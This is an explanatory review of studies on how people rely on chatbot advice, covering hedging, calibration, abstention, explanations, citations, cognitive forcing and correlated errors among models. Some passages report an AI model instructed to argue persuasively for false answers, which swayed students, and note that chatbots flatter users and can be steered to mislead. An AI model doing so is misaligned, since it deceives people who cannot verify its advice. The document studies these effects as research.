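People seldom ask a chatbot to state its confidence as a percentage, so they have to judge it by the chatbot's wording. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested whether hedges such as "I think" and "it is likely that" are a useful guide to that confidence, using 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 11 sets of questions.

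Researchers estimated a model's internal confidence in a sentence by asking the same question several more times and counting how many of the new answers contradicted it. If three out of ten did, the confidence was 70%. They then averaged these figures over all the sentences in which the model used a particular hedge. A model might use "perhaps" for claims it repeats nearly every time, but a reader who knew this could still learn something from the word if the model used it consistently.

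The models didn't use hedges consistently enough for readers to infer how confident they were. Liu and Cohan calculated GPT-5's average internal confidence when it used a given hedge on one set of questions, then used that average to predict its confidence when it used the same hedge on other questions. The predictions were off by an average of 11 percentage points within the same set and 26 points on a different set. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more consistent, with errors of 8 and 12 points, but its hedges all corresponded to nearly the same level of confidence, so readers could learn little from them.

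Most models put their hedges in a similar order across sets of questions, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging at all. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlation between the orderings was 0.86 with unhedged sentences included and 0.39 without them. On this evidence, a reader can learn more from whether a chatbot hedges than from whether it chooses "probably" or "possibly". This finding may not fully apply to everyday use, because the researchers told the models to hedge when uncertain.

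Internal confidence in this sense isn't accuracy either. A model that makes the same mistake every time will score 100%.

Models that write out their working can sound less confident than their internal calculations suggest. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compared two ordinary models with versions trained to reason at length by imitating worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1. A separate model scored how decisive the wording of each step was, from 0 to 1. On graduate-level science questions, Qwen2.5's score fell from 0.96 to 0.58 after this training. The new version wrote many more doubts and corrections, but its confidence, as estimated from its internal calculations, rose slightly, from 0.91 to 0.93. Readers may therefore take hesitation in the working for a warning when it is mostly a habit of style.

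Wording can also be too decisive. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 63% of the study's maths olympiad questions correctly, with a decisiveness of 0.83. On a very hard general exam, it answered only 6% correctly, but its decisiveness was still 0.68.

These results are weaker evidence about reinforcement learning than Wang's, because the two Qwen2.5 versions differ in what they had learned by imitation. But they do show that training can change a model's tone while barely changing its internal confidence. Any claim that a model sounds surer than it "really" is depends on how its internal confidence is measured. Across whole chains of working, decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with a measure based on the probabilities of the model's words, but at only 0.10 with one based on repeated attempts.

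Asking a model to be more open about its doubts doesn't seem to solve the problem. Gani and colleagues tried prompts that had helped earlier models match their wording to their confidence, but the average effect on reasoning models was about zero. Liu and Cohan tried a similar prompt on four models, and the hedges of all four became harder to tell apart.

### What readers infer from the wording

A model's confidence in its answers can be a better guide to their accuracy than readers' confidence in them. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), by Steyvers and colleagues, measures this difference in two ways. The calibration gap is how much more readers' confidence differs from the answers' actual accuracy than the model's confidence does. The discrimination gap is how much better the model's confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones than readers'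 confidence does.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording of each explanation to the model's confidence. For all three language models in the study, both gaps were smaller than with the ordinary explanations. Readers clearly responded to the wording, although their confidence generally still had a larger calibration error than the models' confidence. Part of the original problem, then, was that the ordinary explanations left out useful information about reliability.

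The researchers chose the wording themselves, and Liu and Cohan's results suggest that models would choose their own hedges badly. A developer who wants the benefit would probably have to measure the model's confidence separately and set the wording to match. Any errors in the measurement would carry over into the wording. If a model is 95% confident in answers that are right 60% of the time, wording that matches its confidence will make readers overconfident too.

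### Labels that match and labels that mislead

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested what happens when a system's confidence is wrong. Their 184 participants each attempted 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers. For each puzzle, they gave an answer, saw a suggestion supposedly from an AI system, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The researchers had written the suggestions in advance, and ten of the 20 were right. In an earlier pilot, people working alone had solved only about 26% of the puzzles, so the advice was worth considering.

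On eight puzzles the label matched the suggestion's accuracy, with high confidence for a right answer or low confidence for a wrong one. On seven the label was reversed, and on the other five it was medium. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with matching labels and by 2 points on those with reversed labels.

Fregosi and colleagues call the matching labels "calibrated", but their definition is much stricter than the usual one. Under the usual definition, a system can be perfectly calibrated even if 20% of its high-confidence answers are wrong. Fregosi and colleagues would count each of those wrong answers as miscalibrated, so a system would have to identify all its own mistakes to meet their standard. The gains of 20 and 2 points therefore come from labels that are always right and labels that are always backwards, and a real system's labels would fall in between.

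Participants couldn't see which labels were backwards, and a "low" label made them less likely to follow bad advice but also more likely to reject good advice. The study used the same kind of odds ratios as Campagner's study of clinicians, where a value above 1 means that the mistake was more common than the success. The ratio for keeping a wrong answer despite a right suggestion was 0.53 when the label was "high" and 5.96 when it was "low". The ratio for giving up a right answer for a wrong suggestion was 0.46 with "high" and 0.14 with "low".

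Participants also rated advice labelled high as more useful than advice labelled low (2.48 against 1.87 on a four-point scale). Whether the label matched made much less difference (2.21 against 2.09). Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people may have sensed the mismatches. Another possibility is that some right answers were easy to recognise once people had seen them. Every participant saw the same puzzles with the same labels in the same order, so some of the difference between 20 and 2 points may also come from the puzzles.

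The researchers used words instead of percentages because people disagree about what percentages mean. Some earlier studies treated 75% as high confidence and others as medium. But words lose information that can matter a lot. "High confidence" that a headache can wait might mean 95% or 99.5%. If the woman should go to hospital whenever the risk of an emergency is above 2%, as in the earlier example, she should go at 95% but can stay at home at 99.5%.

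### When the average is ten points off

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, studied a milder and more realistic error. Their 126 participants guessed which of three cities a photograph showed, with help from a system that was right 70% of the time. The system's average stated confidence was 70% for one group, 80% for another and 60% for the third. Here "calibrated" means that average confidence matched average accuracy, a far weaker standard than Fregosi's.

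| Average stated confidence | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 6.5 |
| 70% | 57% | 11.9 |
| 80% | 70% | 7.2 |

The system was equally accurate for all three groups, but a ten-point error in its stated confidence, in either direction, reduced the benefit to participants by around 40%. When the system was overconfident, they followed more of its wrong advice, and when it was underconfident, they rejected more of its correct advice. Only 26% of those with the overconfident system recognised that it was overconfident, and only 29% of those with the underconfident system recognised that it was underconfident.

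In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the system was overconfident or underconfident, and gave them feedback on its answers during practice. About three-quarters now recognised the problem. Those with the overconfident system followed less of its bad advice, but they also came to distrust its predictions and rejected more of its good advice, so their results didn't significantly improve. Zonca's participants, who learned how accurate and how confident each adviser was, similarly struggled to use this information.

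It seems better for developers to correct a system's stated confidence before users see it than to leave users to adjust it themselves. If answers marked 90% prove right 70% of the time, the developer can display 70%. This works only for questions like those the developer used to measure the error. Qwen3-8B's calibration error was 34 points in maths and 47 on general questions, so a correction based on the maths questions would have been too small for the general ones.

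### Declining to advise

A system can also withhold an answer when its confidence is low, which researchers call abstention. Suppose the system from the earlier example, which was right on 70% of one group of questions and 60% of the other, gave no advice on the second group. Its advice would then be right 70% of the time instead of 65%. Users who had followed every answer would now have to answer the second group themselves. Someone who is right 65% of the time alone would improve from 65% to 67.5% overall, but someone who is right only half the time alone would drop from 65% to 60%, because the withheld advice was more accurate than their own answers.

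This calculation assumes that users treat the remaining advice as they did before. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested whether they do. Their 455 participants each made eight decisions about matters such as credit cards, debt and retirement savings. Each decision had four or five options, two of which were good. Participants chose an option, saw a recommendation with reasons, and could then change their choice. They never learned whether they had been right.

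One group received advice on every decision. The other had read that the system gives recommendations when its input is likely to be helpful, and on two of the eight decisions it saw only the message "No advice available." Because the researchers picked those two decisions at random and all the advice in both groups was sound, any difference between the groups came from how people reacted to the system's abstentions.

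Everyone received advice on the last two decisions. Among the 115 participants who rated their own financial skills highest, abstention raised the rate of switching to the recommended option from 38.2% to 53.3%. Among the others, the rate fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, a drop small enough to be chance. People's reactions to abstention depended on whether they thought of themselves as experts, since how well they had actually done on their first choices didn't predict how they reacted.

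Abstention seems to have kept the self-rated experts from losing interest in the advice. When their first choice was poor, those who always received advice accepted 56.7% of it at the start and 41.4% later on. Among those whose system sometimes abstained, acceptance rose from 60.6% to 67.2%. These figures rest on small numbers, and the first group's decline is only borderline significant, but the two groups clearly differed by the end.

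Wolczynski and colleagues think the reason is mental effort. People who trust their own judgement have to reconcile it with every recommendation, and a system that sometimes gives no advice spares them some of that work. The self-rated experts reported about 20% less effort with the abstaining system, while the others reported no change. But the researchers estimate that reduced effort raised experts' acceptance by only 2.3 percentage points, out of a total difference of 15, so most of the effect is unexplained.

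One possible explanation is the study's design. In cases where one group received no advice, the other was advised to pick the second good option, even if they had already chosen the first. Being told to change a good answer might make confident people less receptive to advice. Participants who met more disagreement showed no sign of this, but there were so few self-rated experts that the study could have missed a modest effect.

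A developer who wants professionals to keep using a good system has some reason to let it abstain. But abstention can deprive people without expertise of help they need, and a bare "No advice available" gives them nothing in its place. The woman with the headache may read that message and conclude that there is nothing to worry about. A chatbot that can't judge her headache can still give her a nurse's number and tell her which symptoms are too urgent to wait for that call.

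## Do explanations, warnings and forced reflection help?

Designers have also tried to make users examine advice more closely by adding reasons, sources or warnings, or by making people think before they can accept an answer. Most of these measures change how often people follow advice. Getting people to follow good advice more and bad advice less is harder, and researchers can easily mistake the first effect for the second.

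### Explanations

Early experiments on explanations were disappointing. Following a system's reasoning should help users spot mistakes, but Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept its advice whether it was right or wrong. Explanations from language models can have the same effect. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult questions with two possible answers, along with a language model's reply. People agreed more often with both right and wrong answers when the reply included an explanation.

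Some explanations contradicted themselves. One reply contained the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. People accepted wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contained a contradiction, and 83% of the time when it was consistent. So the contradictions led some people to reject wrong answers, but most missed or ignored them, even though the explanations were short and required no special knowledge.

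People are more likely to check an explanation if checking is easy. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, give the example of a maze. A user who is told only that the maze has a way out has to solve it to check, while a user who is shown the route can check at a glance.

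Much expert advice offers no such short cut. A chatbot might tell the woman with the headache that discomfort in bright light is typical of migraine. This is true, but it doesn't help her unless she knows which more dangerous conditions also cause that discomfort. Facts from outside the model's answer can help more. In one study that Passi and colleagues review, people given this kind of background information accepted 47% of wrong outputs, compared with 61% for people without it. However, the information also made people more confident in their own incorrect judgements.

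### More reliance or better choices?

Another idea is to split a recommendation by type of evidence, so that users can see when the evidence conflicts. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues tested this in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) with 240 people who judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. A language model gave an overall verdict on each car. Some participants also saw its separate verdicts from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone, and some saw explanations. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time.

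| What participants saw | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 67.8% | 56.2% | 61.8% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72.1% | 63.6% | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict, explained | 71.9% | 60.0% | 63.9% |
| Overall and separate verdicts, all explained | 77.4% | 64.6% | 66.9% |

Mishra and colleagues measure appropriate reliance by the share of decisions that were right. That share rose from 61.8% among people who saw only the overall verdict to 66.9% among those who saw the fullest display, but the second group also followed more wrong advice. They followed the system more often in general, which raised their score because the system was right three times out of four. If the first group had followed it equally often, by accepting a random selection of the advice they rejected, they would have been right about 65% of the time. Greater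 reliance alone could therefore account for most of the improvement.

These results suggest checking whether any remedy changes how much people rely on advice or how well they choose when to rely on it. One way to check is to subtract the share of wrong advice people follow from the share of right advice they follow. If both shares rise or fall together, the remedy has mainly changed how much people rely on advice. If the gap between them widens, people have become better at telling good advice from bad, which should reduce what Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss. In the car experiment, the gap was 11.6 points with the simplest display and 12.8 with the fullest. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, payment and feedback widened it from about 8 points to about 35.

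A remedy that only increases reliance can still be useful. If participants had followed every verdict, they would have judged 75% of the cars correctly, more than any group did. But the same display would do harm if the system were less accurate than its users.

Seeing the separate verdicts changed what people did only when those verdicts agreed with each other. On those cars, people who saw them followed 80% of the right advice, compared with 71% for people who didn't, but overruled only 25% of the wrong advice, compared with 37.5%. The researchers had set the overall verdict to be right equally often whether or not the separate verdicts agreed, so agreement was no reason for extra confidence. All the verdicts came from the same model, so they could easily share mistakes.

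### Disclaimers, highlighted words and missing answers

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared ordinary advice from GPT-4o with three modified versions. One added a disclaimer to prompt users to check the answer before accepting it. Another highlighted the words the model was least sure of to draw attention to weak points, and the third left out the final answer so that users would work through the reasoning. The 400 participants each answered two hard logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered alone, saw advice that was good or bad at random, and answered again.

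The table shows the results for the logic questions when the advice differed from a participant's first answer. "Unhelpful" advice includes wrong advice given to participants whose first answer was also wrong.

| Version of the advice | Helpful advice followed | Unhelpful advice followed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 |
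| Final answer left out | 58% | 37% | 21 |

People followed unhelpful advice less often with all three interventions. With highlighting or a missing answer, they also seemed to follow helpful advice less often, though those drops could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer significantly improved appropriate reliance, which Bo and colleagues measured by dividing the rate at which people followed unhelpful advice by the rate at which they followed helpful advice. That result was only just significant and the researchers didn't correct for multiple comparisons, so it needs to be replicated.

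None of the interventions helped people rely on advice more appropriately in the jar task. With ordinary advice, people moved more than halfway towards helpful advice 80% of the time and towards unhelpful advice 61% of the time. When they had to work out the suggested number themselves, they did so 45% of the time for both kinds of advice. Some people probably decided that the calculation wasn't worth the trouble.

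The interventions didn't significantly change how many logic questions people got right, either. Accuracy across all groups rose from 36.0% before the advice to 46.1% after it. It would have reached 62.1% if people had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the model's.

The disclaimer was the same on every answer, so it gave no clue about which advice was wrong. If it helped, it must have made people read more carefully, and this effect may wear off. Participants saw it only four times, but someone who uses a chatbot every day could soon stop noticing it.

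### Answering first or waiting

Researchers use the term "cognitive forcing" for designs that stop people from quickly accepting advice, for example by making them answer before they see it or wait before they can accept it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose. In 2021 Buçinca and colleagues found that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. But it took more effort, and people tended to dislike the designs that worked best. This is a problem for a company whose users can easily switch to a less demanding chatbot.

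A drop in over-reliance isn't enough to show that an intervention helps, because people may be rejecting good advice too. In Fogliato's experiment on predicting arrests, answering before seeing the advice didn't help people choose when to rely on the system. Everyone in Bo's experiment also answered first, a mild form of cognitive forcing, but those given ordinary advice still followed 56% of the unhelpful advice on logic questions.

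Cognitive forcing can also fail to reduce over-reliance. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which 373 participants assessed the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three cognitive forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from the system's recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

### Cited sources

A cited source should help because users can check whether it supports the answer. But a citation can also make an answer look trustworthy to people who never open the source. *Search Arena* (2025), a study of chatbots that search the web, found that users preferred answers with more citations, and that even irrelevant citations counted in an answer's favour.

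Kim and colleagues tested sources as well as explanations. The last two columns of the table show estimates of how often users would be right if the system were more accurate or less accurate, assuming they responded to its right and wrong answers as the participants did.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Users right if the system is right 50% of the time | Users right if it is right 90% of the time |
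|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

In this study, sources led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Without sources, people were more likely to accept wrong answers than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations mainly made people rely on the system more, but if the system were right 90% of the time, this would help users slightly more than sources would. The best remedy therefore depends partly on how accurate the system is.

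Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When the model was wrong, people who opened a source got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway, and most of them still accepted the wrong answer. The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so the results may overstate how much sources help when a chatbot provides worse ones.

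*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that chatbots that search the web made up only 1–2% of their citations. Users can spot a made-up source more easily than a real one that doesn't support the answer.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied how 46 physicians used a system called CORA. The physicians answered questions about skin conditions, saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, although they judged that only 61% of the sources supported CORA's answers.

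| Physician's judgement of the sources | Adopted right advice after a wrong first answer | Gave up a right first answer after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| None supported it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

The physicians had good reason to pay attention to the sources. CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most physicians saw support for its answer, and on 66% of the others. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians usually gave up their own correct answer. The numbers are small, and physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been more likely to think the sources supported it.

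The study's figures suggest that the physicians made more errors by relying on CORA too little than by relying on it too much, although the study's title is a warning about false reliance. They failed to adopt correct advice 61 times and gave up a correct answer for wrong advice 17 times. CORA was right in about 87.5% of all cases, so they would have done better to follow it every time. Even when the physicians saw no support for its advice in the sources, CORA was right in 50 of the 75 cases where only one of the two was right.

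It may help to show users the evidence in the conversation itself. In a survey of 1,000 US users of AI (Warren, Eser and colleagues, *When Should I Trust This?*, 2026), most said they checked chatbots' answers at least some of the time. But *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) recorded what people did with several chatbots, and the rates of clicking on references or hovering over them were below 25% on all of them.

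In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) placed two documents beside each verdict from a fact-checking system, and 64% of the 208 participants opened both for every claim. Participants relied on 73% of the system's right verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones. Every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much they contributed to this gap. Explanations made no difference to reliance, and they seem to have discouraged checking. Among participants without explanations, 83% opened every document, compared with 55–57% of those with explanations.

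### Clarifying questions

A chatbot can give better advice by asking the user for missing facts, as the interviewing versions of Google's symptom chatbot did. Its questions may also affect how carefully people read the advice. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), Zheng, Zheng and colleagues had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or a smart lock. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. Two of the three recommendations each person received broke a stated requirement, for example by offering to install a lock in two weeks when the user needed it within one.

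People who had answered questions accepted 76% of the sound recommendations and 52% of the faulty ones without changes, compared with 61% and 39% for the other group. The difference between the acceptance rates for sound and faulty recommendations was 24 points with questions and 22 without, so the questions made people rely more on the assistant but hardly improved their ability to tell sound recommendations from faulty ones. People who had answered questions also spent an average of 55 seconds reading each recommendation, compared with 81 for the other group, even though they reported no more general trust in the assistant.

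One explanation is that people felt the assistant understood them and saw less need to check its work. They accepted 60% of the faulty recommendations when the mistake was in a part that a question had covered, and 43% when it was elsewhere. Another explanation is that the recommendations suited them better, because the researchers matched options to their answers but chose options at random for the other group. A better match would justify accepting more of the sound recommendations, but not overlooking a missed deadline.

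The researchers planted the mistakes in this experiment, so the chatbot's questions couldn't prevent them. In ordinary use, a good question may improve the advice enough to outweigh the harm from less careful reading. But users shouldn't assume from one good question that the chatbot has considered everything else that matters.

### Adjusting the help to the user's trust

Someone who trusts a system too much needs different help from someone who trusts it too little. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, therefore tried giving people reasons for the advice when their trust was low and reasons against it when their trust was high. Participants answered 30 science questions or, if they were doctors, made 30 diagnoses. After each one, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the system from 0 to 10. Without this help, doctors accepted 26% of the system's wrong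 diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

Srinivasan and Thomason added the share of wrong advice people accepted to the share of right advice they rejected. This total falls only if the gap between acceptance of right advice and acceptance of wrong advice widens, so it directly measures whether people choose better. It fell by 9–38% when people with low trust saw reasons for the advice, and by 19–36% when people with high trust saw reasons against it. Showing everyone the reasons all the time helped less and sometimes did harm.

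A ten-second pause before people could accept the advice also helped when their trust was high. When their trust was low, showing them a message that the AI was "thinking", although it was doing no extra work, didn't help.

These are some of the most encouraging results for any remedy, but each version of the system had only 20 or 30 users. The system also relied on users to report their trust after every question. When the researchers tried to infer trust from users' behaviour instead, their estimates were too inaccurate to identify when trust was very high or low. High trust may also be justified. If a system is nearly always right, giving users reasons against its advice could lead them to abandon good decisions.

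### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, which include software that sorts emergency patients by urgency, assesses people's credit or selects job applicants. Article 15 requires providers to state a system's accuracy in its instructions for use. Article 14 requires them to design the system so that its overseers can remain aware of automation bias. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for uses like these, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

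The accuracy figure goes to the organisation that uses the system, so a patient or job applicant may never see it. The figure can help a hospital decide how much its staff should rely on the system in general, but staff can't use it to identify which recommendations are wrong. A general-purpose chatbot doesn't become high-risk just because someone asks it about a headache, so many people who seek advice at home won't benefit from these rules.

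## How can a user weigh advice they cannot check?

People who need an expert often lack the knowledge to recognise a mistake in the advice, however hard they look, yet many remedies assume that they can. The philosopher John Hardwig concluded that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, disagreed, arguing that a novice who doesn't know an expert's reasons for a conclusion can still have grounds for thinking that they are good, or better than a rival's.

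Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice could use to choose between experts who disagree:

- the arguments the experts offer
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals of the experts by people who know the field, including formal qualifications
- signs of interest or bias
- the experts' track records

Goldman was writing about human experts. Most of these are weaker evidence about a language model than about a person.

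### Good arguments for wrong answers

An argument can support a conclusion directly if the novice can see that its premises are true and that the conclusion follows. This is rare, because usually only experts can judge the premises. An argument can also support a conclusion indirectly. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns against giving much weight to quick, smooth replies, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them without knowing the subject well.

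A language model can argue fluently for either side of a question. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had 123 students answer 30 hard questions in subjects such as physics and probability. The students then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue as persuasively as it could for a particular answer, true or false. The last conversation was always about a question the student had felt unsure of, and GPT-4.5 argued against the student's answer. Students switched to its answer 76% of the time when it was true and 82% of the time when it was false, a difference that could be due to chance.

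Ordinary chatbots aren't instructed to defend falsehoods, but they can still defend their own mistakes fluently. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models without internet access 737 questions that called for a written answer. Across the 11,055 answers, how well an answer addressed the question was almost unrelated to whether it was correct (a correlation of 0.08).

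If a chatbot argues badly or contradicts itself, the user has a reason to doubt its advice, but a coherent explanation is only slight evidence that the advice is right.

### Credentials, interests and past answers

A qualification shows that established experts have judged someone competent. *Investigating the Impacts of Generative AI on Information Seeking* (2026) describes expertise as requiring both accomplishment and recognition by others, and questions whether AI systems can claim that status. A chatbot's nearest equivalent to a qualification is a test score. In the Colombian study, the best model answered 90.5% of multiple-choice questions correctly, but no model averaged above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness when it had to write its own answers. That measure is strict, but when a legal expert's team read a sample of the answers, they found only 42% of them useful to a practising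 lawyer.

The models ranked in nearly the same order on both kinds of question (a correlation of 0.94), so test scores can help a user choose which system to ask, even if they don't show how far to believe it. But Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that using one model's answers as the key inflates weaker models' scores, because mistakes they share with that model are marked correct.

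A novice can often find out about an adviser's interests more easily than about their competence. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A chatbot earns no commission for recommending a pension, so it may be free of some biases that affect human advisers. But its developer has an interest in keeping users happy, and can give the model instructions that users never see. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) reports that people can easily make models give misleading answers about science, and concludes that the same is possible in any field.

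Users may notice an assistant's errors without recognising their cause. In the GPT-4.5 experiment, students whose assistant had kept giving wrong answers knew that it was often wrong, but they thought it about as likely that the errors were accidental as that the assistant had been instructed to mislead them. Goldman adds that a bias is especially hard to detect when a whole field shares it. If every developer gains from pleasing users, comparing chatbots won't reveal the flattery they share.

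Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. Few people can predict whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there then can see whether the prediction was right. Someone who keeps making such predictions correctly must know something other people don't.

People can learn from a track record only if they find out which answers were right. Jones and colleagues told students the correct answer after each conversation. By the last one, students had only partly learned which assistants to trust, following consistently right ones 95% of the time and consistently wrong ones 61% of the time. When the researchers withheld the correct answers, people followed consistently wrong assistants 48% of the time and consistently right ones 38%. A person who takes advice about a pension may wait decades for feedback, and even then may not be able to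 tell the effect of the advice from luck.

A short record is also weak evidence that a system is reliable. A system that is wrong 10% of the time has a 12% chance of getting 20 answers in a row right. Success on one kind of question doesn't guarantee success on another, even within the same subject. On Colombian law, the models' average correctness was 0.51 for explaining the difference between two legal concepts and 0.24 for identifying which judge had decided a case. A record also applies only to a particular version of a system. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4.5, so anyone who had learned when to trust it would have to start again with its successor.

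### Asking a second system

People who doubt a chatbot's answer often hear that they should ask another chatbot. Whether agreement between the two means much depends on how they came to agree. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. Once a first adviser has made a claim, hearing a second adviser agree should multiply the odds that the claim is true by this ratio:

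(chance that the second agrees if the first is right) / (chance that the second agrees if the first is wrong)

A guru's blind follower agrees with the guru whether a claim is true or false, so the likelihood ratio of the follower's agreement is 1 and it adds no evidence, however reliable the guru is. The same is true of someone who repeats 80% of what the guru says, if they are just as likely to repeat a false claim as a true one.

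Language models make many of the same mistakes, even though they don't copy one another in this way. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors. On the Colombian multiple-choice questions, the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

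Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two systems are wrong together. If p and q are their error rates and r is the correlation between their errors:

Share of cases where both are wrong = pq + r × √(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

Suppose two chatbots each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong. The table shows what happens on 1,000 questions.

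| Correlation between errors | Both right | Both wrong | They disagree | Chance of error when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 810 | 10 | 180 | 1.2% |
| 0.4 | 846 | 46 | 108 | 5.2% |
| 1 | 900 | 100 | 0 | 10% |

A correlation of 0.4 between chatbots' errors is realistic. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found an average of 0.39 among nine models from seven companies. At that level, a second chatbot's agreement lowers the chance that the first is wrong from 10% to about 5%. If their errors were independent, it would lower the chance to about 1%. In Goldman's terms, agreement multiplies the odds that the answer is right by about 2 instead of 9.

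Disagreement is more informative than agreement. When two equally accurate chatbots give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, each is equally likely to be right, so the user's confidence in the first answer should fall from 90% to 50%. But the user gets this warning less often when the chatbots share errors. In the example, the second chatbot contradicts 54 of the first one's 100 mistakes, but would contradict 90 if their errors were independent.

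Asking many more systems doesn't help much. Kohli's nine models judged whether one statement followed from another, and together they provided about as much information as two independent models. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 64–72% overall for each model alone. Nine equally accurate but independent models would have been right 99.99% of the time when they all agreed.

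A majority vote can do worse than the best model. On Colombian law, the vote of all 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best one. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a user would have had no way of knowing which. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that combining models rarely beat using the best one. The gains came from combining models that failed on different questions, but all 67 models in the study failed on the same 5% of one set of maths problems.

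Consulting chatbots from different companies is sensible but may achieve little. Gorbett and colleagues read models' verdicts on claims from the models' internal activity. Errors were less correlated between models from different families than between models from the same family (0.26 against 0.36 by one method). But pairs from different families accepted the same false claims almost as often (8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8%), because the rate of shared errors also depends heavily on each model's accuracy.

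For numerical forecasts, a second model may add even less. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of three models on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Averaging the forecasts of two equally accurate forecasters reduces the typical error by about 6% when the correlation between their errors is 0.77 and by about 23% when it is 0.2.

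People also tend to misread agreement among advisers. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 348 people advice from one, three or five simple statistical models, each of which was right 70% of the time. People were more accurate with a small panel than with a single adviser, but larger panels brought no further gain. They relied too much on panels that agreed, and a single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform. Disagreement can mislead people too. Mishra and colleagues cite a study in which a conflicting second opinion made people rely less on an AI system, whether or not the system was right. A user whose two chatbots disagree therefore has good reason to look further before preferring the second.

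### Which other checks are worth the trouble?

The evidence that forming an answer first protects people from bad advice is weak. Everyone in the GPT-4.5 experiments answered before the conversation, and many still gave up correct answers. The experiments had no comparison group, so they can't show whether people would have done worse without answering first. But users who note down their own view can at least tell afterwards whether the chatbot agreed with them or changed their mind.

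Chatbots tend to agree with their users, so their agreement means more when the user hasn't revealed a preferred answer. Wording the question neutrally may not solve the problem, but it takes little effort, so it is worth doing even without a trial showing that it works.

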